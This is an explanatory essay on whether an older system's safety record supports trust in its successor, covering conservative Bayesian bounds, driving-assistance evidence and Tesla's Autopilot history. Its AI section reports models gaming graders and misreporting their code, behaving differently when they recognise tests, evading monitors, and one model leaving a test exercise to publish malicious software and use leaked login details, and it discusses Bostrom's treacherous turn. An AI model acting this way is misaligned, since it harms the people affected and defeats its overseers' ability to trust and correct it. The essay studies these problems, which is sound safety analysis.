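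The bound comes from a method called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence arrives. People rarely have grounds for so much detail. In the conservative version, they state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation finds the worst prior consistent with those beliefs. An assessor who has not tested the new system has no evidence against the possibility that it always fails, so the calculation allows for it. The bound may therefore seem absurdly pessimistic, since a shutdown system that always failed would not pass its first test.

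Passing even a few tests greatly lowers the new system's worst-case expected failure probability. Littlewood and colleagues calculate this bound for an assessor who is 99% sure, rather than certain, that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001. The table shows the bound after the new system passes a series of tests.

| Tests passed without failure | 90% confident that the new system is no worse | 99% confident | Certain |
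|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.00171 | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

For the assessor who is 90% confident, ten clean tests lower the bound from about 1 in 9 to about 1 in 195, because a system that fails on most demands would almost never pass all ten. Without the old record, the same tests would give a bound of 3/10, which is too weak to be useful. The old record and the new tests together therefore support a much lower bound than either does alone. This assumes the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful for AI models that can recognise a test.

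The bound never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes. The assessor has said that the old system's failure probability is probably at most 0.001, and that the new one's is probably no higher. Both statements would be true if each system had a failure probability of exactly 0.001. The calculation uses the worst case consistent with the assessor's statements, so it gives no weight to the possibility that either system is safer.

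To get below this floor, the assessor needs evidence that the old system might be far more reliable than the stated bound. In another of the paper's examples, the assessor is also 50% confident that the old system has no faults. With 90% confidence in the no-worse claim, 10,000 clean tests then lower the bound to 0.000037. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) argues that confidence in perfection can be reasonable if a design is simple enough that its makers had a chance of getting it right. Large neural networks are not nearly that simple, so AI developers will rarely be able to lower the bound this way.

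### Why the old system's reliability is an optimistic starting point

Suppose an assessor is certain that a new system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues show that it is optimistic for the assessor to use their probabilities for the old system as the prior for the new one and then update them with the new system's test results. This method looks cautious because the new system is at least as good as the one those probabilities describe.

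A simplified, invented example shows why. The old system is equally likely to fail once in 10,000 demands (excellent) or once in 100 (mediocre). Under the shortcut, the new system has the same two possible failure rates. It then passes 1,000 tests. A mediocre system would almost certainly have failed at least one, so the assessor concludes that the new system is excellent and expects about 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

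But the new system could be no worse than the old one and still fall between excellent and mediocre. If the old system was mediocre, the new one may have improved modestly, to 1 failure in 1,000. It still wouldn't be good enough, but it would be much more likely than the old one to pass all 1,000 tests. Its chance of doing so is 37%, so it remains a serious possibility. An assessor who allows for it should expect about 3.6 failures in 10,000 demands, more than three times as many as the shortcut suggests.

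The shortcut is harmless before any testing, because a system that is certainly no worse than the old one is, in the worst case, exactly as reliable. The error appears once the new system starts to pass tests. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' numerical examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about 0.001. After the new system passes 100,000 tests, its worst-case figure is 0.0000263, but the shortcut would give about 0.0000089, roughly a third of that. A regulator could easily accept the shortcut because every step in the calculation looks careful.

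### Conditions the old version never met

Throughout these calculations, Littlewood and colleagues assume that the new system does the same job as the old one in the same environment. A capability step breaks that assumption. Showing that the new system is no worse requires comparing how often the two systems fail on the same demands, which is impossible for city driving if the old system never drove in a city.

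The same mathematics applies when one system moves to a new environment that its engineers believe is no harsher than the old one. That belief can be wrong too. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the guidance platform that the European rocket Ariane 5 reused from Ariane 4. It had worked well on the older rocket, but Ariane 5 reached higher horizontal speeds early in its flight. The platform's software could not handle them, and the first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996.

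*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) divides demands into types, such as motorway miles and city miles. The overall probability of failure is the sum of tᵢ × qᵢ over all types, where tᵢ is the share of demands that are of type i and qᵢ is the chance of failure on a demand of that type.

One use of the formula is to justify stress tests. If engineers give a system more of the difficult demands than it will meet in practice, and its chance of failing on each type of demand stays the same, it will fail at least as often in testing as in use. Its test record then gives a cautious estimate of how often it will fail in use.

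A restricted version is in the opposite position, because its developer has usually removed the difficult demands. A driving assistant that works only on motorways covers no city miles, so its chance of failure in the city does not affect its record. Another year of motorway driving would not show whether it would crash once in a million city miles or at every second junction.

Suppose a driving assistant has covered 3 million motorway miles without a crash. The 95% upper confidence bound on its crash rate is then 1 per million miles. An update lets it drive in cities, where its owners do 30% of their driving. If it crashes once every 10,000 miles there, its overall rate will be at least 30 crashes per million miles, which is 30 times the old bound, even if it never crashes on a motorway.

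An assessor can correct for a change in the mix of demands by recalculating the sum with the new shares, if the software stays the same and the record shows separate results for each type. This works well only for types that were already common. If snow accounted for 1% of those 3 million miles, the assistant has driven just 30,000 miles in snow. The bound for snow is then 1 crash per 10,000 miles, which is weak evidence for a launch in Norway.

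In *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, Ladkin (2013) describes a hypothetical temperature sensor that has trouble in new conditions even though they are within its specification. The sensor has run for more than half a million hours in industrial plants without a dangerous failure. The plants rarely overheated, and when they did, their operators shut them down, and the sensor's software restarted with the plant.

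A new customer's plant gets that hot for a few hours every day. The sensor is designed for such temperatures, but its new chips report errors more often in the heat. The errors now pile up until they overflow the memory set aside for logging them, and the sensor stops working about once every two weeks. The customer's safety requirement allows one such failure in about ten years. The software had this fault all along, but the shutdowns had kept it from doing any harm.

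Differences in conditions also distort comparisons with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock used the death rate for all American roads because they were considering cars that could drive anywhere, and they note that a more limited system needs a different benchmark. A member of an engineers' mailing list calculated how many miles would show that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions". The engineer Philip Koopman, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, also warns against comparing a system's record in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk ones. For example, an assistant used only on motorways may appear safer than the average driver across all roads, yet be no safer than the average driver on a motorway.

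Opening a system to more people can also make its earlier safety record insufficient, even if the newcomers use it exactly as the early users did. Zhao and colleagues point out that people usually care about how many failures will happen over a system's whole life. To be 99% confident of no failures in 100 demands, an assessor needs a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per demand. For 10,000 demands, it has to be about 1 in a million. A record that was long enough for a trial with 100 volunteers may therefore be far too short for a release to everyone.

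### Errors that the driver caught

Kalra and Paddock note that developers almost always test autonomous cars with trained operators who are ready to take over. Driver-assistance systems also rely on their owners to take over. A supervised car's crash record therefore reflects both the software and the person watching it, but a successor that needs no supervision will have only the software to prevent crashes.

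For another example, suppose a driving system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and its driver catches 99 of every 100 errors. The remaining error causes a crash, so the car crashes once every 1,000,000 miles. The company then releases a successor that has no driver and makes half as many errors, one every 20,000 miles. Nobody is there to catch them, so the car crashes every 20,000 miles, 50 times as often as before.

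In general, the crash rate is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the driver misses. Crash statistics measure only that product, so a poor system with an alert driver can have the same crash record as an excellent system with no driver. To keep the same crash rate, the successor in the example would have to make 100 times fewer errors than its predecessor, or one every million miles. If the driver had caught 999 errors in 1,000, the successor would have to make 1,000 times fewer.

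In reality, many errors are harmless because no other car is nearby. This lowers the crash rate of both versions but leaves the 50-fold difference unchanged, as long as drivers are equally good at catching harmful and harmless errors.

Supervision can also weaken while the company still requires it. If the successor makes half as many errors and its driver stays just as attentive, the crash rate should halve. But if the driver gets used to the smoother ride and catches only 97 errors in 100, the car crashes about every 670,000 miles, more often than before the update. Better software makes this inattention more likely because the driver has less to catch, and the old record contains no sign of it.

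A company can learn much more from its supervised miles if it counts errors as well as crashes. Over a million miles, the first system in the example would make about 100 errors and have one crash. The company could infer very little about the true crash rate from one crash, but 100 logged errors would give it a good idea of how the same software would do on its own. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 96 failures are enough to estimate a failure rate to within 20% at 95% confidence.

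Such a log is hard to collect. Drivers take over when they don't need to, and they correct small errors without thinking about it. For each takeover, engineers have to judge what the car would have done otherwise. Developers do this kind of analysis, according to Kalra and Paddock, but the results depend on the developers' judgement about crashes that never happened. A regulator would have good reason to ask for the underlying data before relying on these estimates.

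The same reasoning applies outside cars. An assistant that drafts emails for a person to check may have a spotless history because its users fixed its mistakes before sending. If the developer then lets it send emails by itself, that history is a poor guide to how many embarrassing emails will go out, and the developer would learn more from the number of drafts that users had to correct.

### How much should old evidence count?

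IEC 61508 lets engineers use some components that were not developed to the standard if their operating history is good enough to count them as "proven in use". For software, the part of the standard reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards sets strict conditions. The new application's inputs must be similar to those in the history, and there must have been an effective system for reporting failures. The application must also use exactly the version of the software that the history covers, so even a one-line correction means building up a new history.

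Other parts of the standard are less strict about how similar the conditions of use must be. Omron, a maker of industrial controls, explains in its summary *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* that past conditions may be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the new ones. If the conditions differ at all, engineers must use analysis and testing to show that hidden faults are unlikely enough.

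Ladkin thinks this kind of wording is too lax. In his sensor example, an assessor judges the hot plant "sufficiently similar" to the earlier ones because its temperatures are within the sensor's specification. After the failures, the supplier fixes the logging fault and releases version 1.5. Ladkin argues that the half million hours version 1.4 ran cannot count as evidence for the new version, because the software and the conditions have changed and the old failure reporting missed the fault that mattered.

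*Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, a post on an engineers' mailing list, describes replacement clauses that would require the new use to match the recorded use in every statistically relevant way, and the record to be accurate. The standard is now being revised, and IEC (2025) put a draft third edition of Part 4 to a vote.

Strict rules also have drawbacks, as Ladkin's story shows. Version 1.5 eventually runs for half a million hours in hot plants without failing, which is enough to show that it fails at most once in 100,000 hours. The next customer needs a system that fails at most once in a million hours, so the supplier honestly replies that it will need another two or three years. The customer buys from a competitor that records less and never changes its software. A rule that discards the whole record after every change can thus give companies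 a reason to leave known faults unfixed.

Salako and colleagues call it "too Draconian" to count an old record as evidence only if the system and its conditions are identical. They agree that after a change, the old record is no longer a sample of the new system's behaviour, but they argue that it is still relevant because small changes rarely make a system drastically less reliable. The old record is especially valuable for systems that must almost never fail, since nobody can test those for long enough to rely on new evidence alone.

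They propose that developers say exactly why they believe the new version is no worse, and claim only as much confidence as that reason supports. If engineers have fixed a known bug, their confidence should depend on how often similar fixes have made things worse. If they have built the new version with better methods, they should allow for the chance that a good process sometimes produces a bad product. The case is stronger if they have kept the old system and added an independent safety monitor. The new system should then fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed, so it is no worse however often each situation arises, although a monitor can occasionally introduce a fault of its own.

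This last argument holds only if the new version is fully compatible with the old one in Bansal and colleagues' sense, and none of the retrained models in their tests was. An AI developer may still be able to defend the claim that the new version is no worse on average, but would have to defend it again if the mix of cases changed.

Salako and colleagues show what a good argument can achieve, using the example of a company that has tested an autonomous vehicle in one city and wants to use it in another. The company wants to be 95% confident that the vehicle causes no more than 1 death per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. Its engineering work has already made it 90% confident that the vehicle is 100 times safer than this limit. Without evidence from the first city, it would need 75.5 million miles without a death in the second. This is less than RAND's 275 million only because the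 company starts out so confident.

If the company is also 95% confident that the second city is no harder to drive in, miles from the first city can reduce the miles it needs in the second, in some cases to zero. At 80% confidence, most of this benefit disappears. While the company is less confident about the city than about its own engineering, becoming somewhat more confident about the city doesn't change how many miles it needs. A very short record from the first city doesn't reduce the miles needed either.

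A very long record of perfect miles in the first city can even increase the number of miles the method requires in the second. This is because the worst case that fits what the company has said is then a vehicle that is superb in the first city but just misses the target in the second. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find such a belief unreasonable. They advise assessors who get a result like this to check whether they have left out something they know or made a mistake in turning their evidence into probabilities. They also warn against choosing whichever assumptions give the most favourable answer.

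This kind of argument doesn't work for the motorway assistant, because city streets are clearly harder than motorways. The company therefore has to collect evidence in cities. Its earlier products may still provide some evidence. Zhao and colleagues treat a series of similar products that have run for a long time without failing as evidence about the process that produced them, and so indirectly about the next product from that process. But they apply this only to products that solve a similar problem. If a company's last five motorway assistants worked well, that is evidence about its next motorway assistant, but not necessarily about one for cities.

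## Can greater capability itself make past good behaviour a poor guide?

An old system's record is a useful guide to its successor only if the old system would have behaved the same way when nobody was checking. Engineers can assume this of a reactor's shutdown software, which cannot distinguish a test from an emergency. AI models sometimes can distinguish tests from real use, and more capable models may be better at it. A more capable model could therefore have a cleaner record because it is better at passing tests, even if it is no safer.

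### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a future in which AI runs cars, trains and military drones, and occasionally kills people through errors of judgement. Engineers respond by making the systems smarter, after which driverless cars crash less often and drones hit fewer bystanders. After years of such improvement, society concludes that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. In this scenario, real data support the conclusion, and the people who predicted disaster have so far been wrong.

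Researchers then develop an AI with general intelligence and keep it in a sealed test environment. It behaves well there, and better as they make it smarter, so they let it out. But an AI whose goals conflicted with theirs would also behave well in the test, as long as it understood that they would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. Once nobody can stop it, that reason for behaving well disappears. Bostrom calls the resulting change in behaviour a treacherous turn.

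A small increase in capability could abruptly end an AI's good behaviour. Suppose an AI would gain G by successfully defying its makers and lose L by failing, and its chance of success is q. Defiance benefits it on average only if qG > (1 − q)L, or equivalently q > L/(G + L). If L is nine times G, the threshold is 90%. Versions with a 1%, 30% and 80% chance of success would all behave perfectly, but a slightly more capable successor with a 91% chance would not.

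The argument needs several premises, and each of them could be false.

| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| Early systems fail mainly through lack of ability, so improving them makes them safer. | Some early failures come from bad aims, and investigators recognise this. |
| A later system has lasting goals that conflict with its makers' goals. | Training gives it the intended goals, or no lasting goals at all. |
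| It understands that good behaviour pays while it is weak, and it can keep up the pretence. | It lacks this understanding, or it misbehaves too early and its makers notice. |
| Its makers can't tell pretence from the real thing. | They can inspect its internal workings, or build tests that look exactly like real use. |
| It eventually becomes too powerful for anyone to stop. | Controls improve as fast as its abilities do. |

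A clean record is stronger evidence that a system is trustworthy when its makers are better able to detect pretence. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is pretending, and that a pretender would slip up once in 1,000 tests. After 3,000 tests without a slip, the chance of pretence falls to about 0.55%. If a more capable pretender would slip up only once in a million tests, the same record would be almost no evidence against pretence, and the chance would stay at almost exactly 10%.

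Bostrom also describes a turn that involves no pretence. An AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it does this by being useful, but later it becomes clever enough to discover that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal never changed, but while it was less capable, it could reach that goal only by doing what its makers intended.

Greater capability can make a system's record of good behaviour a poor guide in three ways. The system may gain abilities that let it fail in new ways, which leaves the record accurate but incomplete. It may also recognise tests and behave differently in them, or find ways to satisfy its graders without doing the task. Both of these make the record misleading, even about the tasks it covers.

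### New abilities and new failures

A system that can work for longer has more chances to do harm, even if each action is no more likely to be harmful. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and the actions are independent, a job of 20 actions has a 0.2% chance of including a harmful one. For a job of 1,880 actions, the chance is 17%.

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took about that many actions in the worst of four incidents that the company examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each incident, testers had asked a model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but someone had mistakenly left a connection open. Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to publish a malicious program on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python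 software. Fifteen outside machines installed the program, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's live database.

Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and that had no intended solution within its scope. Good behaviour in other exercises was accurate evidence about those exercises, but a poor guide to behaviour in one of this kind.

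OpenAI ran into a similar problem with a model that could work for longer than its predecessors. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who wrote that "novel risks can emerge" as systems work over longer periods. The company had been using the model internally and took it down for further testing. It could do this because it found the problems before releasing the model to the public.

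### Models that recognise tests

Signs that models recognise tests appeared early in 2025 and soon became stronger. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, first saw unprompted signs in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which remarked in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases that it might be in a test. OpenAI's o3 showed the same behaviour much more strongly. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

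Test awareness may grow as a side effect of making models more capable. A March 2026 study of o3 and newer OpenAI models, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that checks models for deception, found that reasoning about tests and oversight increased while OpenAI was training the models to improve their abilities. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses test awareness alongside the question of whether fixed tests predict behaviour elsewhere. The company also monitors models during training and use, simulates their release, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.

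Most of these measurements depend on what a model writes while it works out an answer. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier training version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised just as many and written about them less, which would be worrying.

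Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, which can depend on what the model thinks the test is for. In a 2025 experiment described in Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, OpenAI and Apollo found that reasoning about being tested made a model take fewer covert actions. But in 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that the company's Gemini model acted unethically more often when it thought an artificial scenario was a puzzle or a hacking game.

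In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken view of the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a false purpose lowered the rate.

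Those tests made the models look less safe than they were in use. A cautious assessor might welcome an error in that direction, but can't count on it for the next version. A successor that guesses the purpose of the tests more accurately will score higher even if it behaves the same in real use.

A small experiment in November 2026 suggests such a change can happen between neighbouring versions. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line barely affected Claude Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it.

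Tests as obvious as that line would miss about four-fifths of Fable 5.2's cheating on this task. The same tests would have measured Fable 5.1's cheating fairly accurately, so a developer relying on that record would have had no warning of the failure. The result comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

In the Mythos 5 incident, the model apparently mistook reality for a test. It repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. In July, Anthropic largely took this at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, the company thought the model had been discounting evidence because it interfered with the model's task.

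To check this, Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action on its own. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning only about 1% of the time.

The researchers then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model went on acting outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. It gave up the original route only when a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the program.

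Mythos 5 also admitted possible real-world harm more often when the researchers described their question as a private note (27% of cases) than when they didn't (13%). The incident falls far short of Bostrom's scenario, since Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task. But it does show that a model's account of its own beliefs can be poor evidence about why it acts. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads models' reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident because it accepted Mythos 5's claim that nothing was real.

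### Satisfying graders without doing the task

Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that score well with a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model. For a weak model, doing the task may be the only way to get a good score. A more capable model may find shortcuts that score well because the grader doesn't notice them.

Undetected cheating can inflate a successor's record. Suppose an old model completes 70% of its tasks and fakes another 2% without being caught, while its successor completes 75% and fakes another 15%. The successor scores 90% to the old model's 72%, but 13 of the 18 extra points come from cheating.

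*当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI tested whether models follow their developers' wishes or their graders' preferences. These are hard to separate because graders normally reward what developers want, so the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying, and the other learned the reverse.

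In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not edit a file, but could finish its programming task only by editing it. A version of o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so a model that followed their wishes would have broken the promise more often in the second case. Before the researchers made the leaders and the grader disagree, nobody could have told from the model's good behaviour which of the two it was following.

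Models that learn to game graders may also start to misbehave in other ways. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an Anthropic study in August found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

Developers and outside testers look for cheating, but they can count only the cases they detect. The British government's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules forbid. It uses another AI model to search for cases and, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some.

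In runs that a grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers in its own code, which hid what its solution was doing. When peralice first looked at these runs, the grader seemed to be wrong, and the misreporting became clear only on a closer look. If more capable models disguise their shortcuts better, testers will miss a larger share of them, and a falling rate of detected cheating may partly reflect better disguise.

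### Evidence that newer models behave better

Many measurements nonetheless suggest that alignment, or how well a model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions, has improved from one version to the next. Anthropic simulated the situation that Mythos 5 had faced and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and another newer model, Claude Opus 5. The two newer models also had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on a separate test that Anthropic had kept out of their training.

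The company has some idea why, because biased reasoning on that separate test fell when it added more training exercises aimed at alignment. Knowing the cause gives developers a better reason than a trend alone to expect the next version to improve, and this kind of reason could support a no-worse claim.

Some of the newest models also do well in independent tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A gap that wide between current models means that capability alone can't determine how much a model cheats, so developers' choices must matter too.

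How good a model looks depends heavily on the test. According to InternetUA, Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's cases. On a benchmark that peralice helped to develop, the rates were roughly 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. But on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, Fable 5.2 seemed to exploit the flaws about as much as Opus 5.5 did. Its lower rate on the benchmark may therefore have come partly from recognising tasks designed to catch cheats.

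Anthropic is similarly careful about its rebuilt incident. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% rate may overstate the danger in real use. The drop from 80% could also overstate the improvement if the newer models are mainly better at spotting simulations.

These measurements support extending trust by a small step, from one version to the next, on tasks like those in the tests, though even then there can be exceptions. Biased reasoning had generally declined across Anthropic's released models, but Mythos 5 did unusually badly. Anyone extending the earlier trend by one version would have expected too much of it.

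Failures have also tended to appear early and in mild form, whereas Bostrom described perfect behaviour followed by disaster. Anthropic regards the incidents as severe cases of known flaws, because its earlier reports on its models had described milder forms of them. In those reports, Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' login details. When a model misbehaves clumsily while it is still weak, its makers have a chance to correct it, which is much of the case for releasing models gradually.

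Early failures are most useful when the next step in capability is small enough that a flaw will reappear before it can do serious damage. In Anthropic's case, the milder failures revealed the kind of misbehaviour but not how severe it could be. Mowshowitz argues that learning from each release can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that patching one symptom after another leaves them "sitting on a time bomb". Patches may also teach a model to avoid only the misbehaviour its developers have noticed.

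Neighbouring versions usually share much of their training data and methods, so a good record for one is some evidence about how the next will behave. That evidence is stronger for a routine update than for a new generation. Anthropic investigated the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, less deeply than the others. It had discovered that incident later, but it also noted that the model was older and had been trained on a significantly different mix of exercises. If a developer sees less to learn about its current models from one that is only a few versions old, outsiders should be cautious about treating that model's good behaviour as a guide to its successors.

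Developers have other defences when they can't fully trust a model. Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. But Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that OpenAI's Astra is very good at avoiding monitoring, and that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time.

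It is hardest to justify extending trust to a successor that its makers could not stop. An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not, and that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would act without human control. This goes further than the current evidence, since the 2026 tests did reveal a good deal of misbehaviour, although people could still switch off every model in those tests.

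One way to avoid relying on good behaviour is to test whether a model could keep up a pretence at all. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, designed tests of abilities they believe a model would need to pursue hidden goals. If a model can't evade oversight or reason about its own situation, its good behaviour is unlikely to be a long-term strategy. This reasoning applies to any successor that still lacks these abilities. If a successor has them, a poor score is ambiguous, because a model that could keep up a pretence might also be able to fail the test on purpose.

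## What happened as Tesla's driver assistance was given more to do?

Tesla drivers are the closest real counterpart to the imagined driver with the motorway assistant. Over eleven years, Tesla extended one product line from motorways to city streets and then to driverless taxis. It delivered many of the changes as updates to cars people already owned.

| Date | What Tesla added | Which limit it lifted |
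|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Autopilot, which steers, keeps its distance and changes lanes, mainly on motorways | The driver no longer had to steer, but still had to supervise |
| October 2020 | A test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also handles city streets and junctions | Operating limits, for selected owners only |
| November 2022 | Access to FSD for any North American owner who had paid for it | Who could use it |
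| June 2025 | Taxi rides in Austin, Texas, with a human observer in the car | Supervision from the driver's seat |
| 3 September 2026 | The Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals | The usual controls for taking over |

### The evidence behind each step

When Tesla released Autopilot, other carmakers already sold systems that kept a car in its lane and at a distance from traffic. According to AP's *Why Tesla Autopilot is being recalled* (2023), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, presented automatic lane changes as Autopilot's advance over these systems and called Autopilot a profound experience.

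Safety figures came later, in June 2016, when Tesla announced the first known death in a car on Autopilot. It said that owners had driven just over 130 million miles with the system on. The American average was one death every 94 million miles. But one death is too few to compare the two rates reliably. Even if the true Autopilot rate had been one death every 27 million miles, there would have been a 5% chance of at most one death in 130 million miles. Autopilot was also probably used mostly on motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads.

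Tesla's city-driving software, FSD, had no record in cities at first, so Tesla built one by restricting who could use it. It gave FSD to a small group of owners in October 2020, and from 2021 it admitted others based on a score for how cautiously they drove. This limited the harm a bad version could do, but the record came from people who were probably better than most at catching the software's mistakes. Tesla dropped the score requirement in November 2022. Three months later, it recalled 362,758 cars because FSD could, among other faults, drive straight ahead from a turn-only lane.

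The public evidence for the taxis was even more limited. In late May 2025, Musk wrote that Tesla had been testing cars in Austin for several days with nobody in the driver's seat and no incidents. If ten cars had each driven 200 miles a day for five days without an incident, that would support only the conclusion that incidents happen no more often than once every 3,300 miles. Tesla had a far longer record from FSD in private cars, but there a driver was ready to correct the system.

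### Owners' trust and attention

Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns surveyed Tesla owners online in April and May 2016, about half a year after Autopilot's release. *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dikmen, 2017) analyses the answers of 109 people who had used it. Their average trust in Autopilot was 4.02 on a five-point scale, up from 2.83 when they first tried it. Trust had risen even among the 62% who had seen the car do something unexpected, although they trusted Autopilot less than the others did at first and later. In most of these incidents the car lost track of the lane, and sometimes it headed towards oncoming traffic.

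Some of this rise may have been reasonable. The owners had learned what Autopilot could do, nearly all had taken control when it failed, and none of the incidents they reported ended badly. But they rated their initial trust from memory, so people who had come to like Autopilot may have exaggerated how sceptical they had been. Dikmen and Burns recruited them through forums and social media, and 94% of respondents rated their computer skills as above average or expert. They answered before Tesla announced the first death involving Autopilot.

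When new software arrived, most of these owners consulted several sources rather than assuming it would work like the previous version. They may have done so because Tesla's release notes left them unsure what the update would do in practice. Other owners may do less research.

Dikmen also warned that drivers might pay less attention as failures became rarer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later filmed volunteers driving cars, including a Volvo with automatic steering, in a four-week trial published in 2020. By the end, the Volvo's drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start.

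In 2024 IIHS reported on 14 people new to Autopilot who drove a Tesla for a month. They received 3,858 reminders to pay attention over about 12,000 miles with the system on. They learned to respond before the reminders escalated, but they also spent more time looking away or doing other things, so a company that counted only escalated warnings would have concluded that its drivers were becoming more careful.

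### The Autopilot recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas hit emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been on. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators excluded 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, or the evidence was unclear.

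In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. In 109 of these crashes, investigators could work out when the hazard came into view. In 59 of those, an attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact. Across 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

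Drivers who react in time mostly avoid crashing, so a sample of crashes exaggerates how inattentive drivers are in general. But the drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention, which is the more damaging finding. NHTSA compared Autopilot with similar systems from other carmakers and found Tesla an outlier, with weak checks on the driver and few limits on where the system would work. Autopilot also resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and switched its own steering off when they did, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving.

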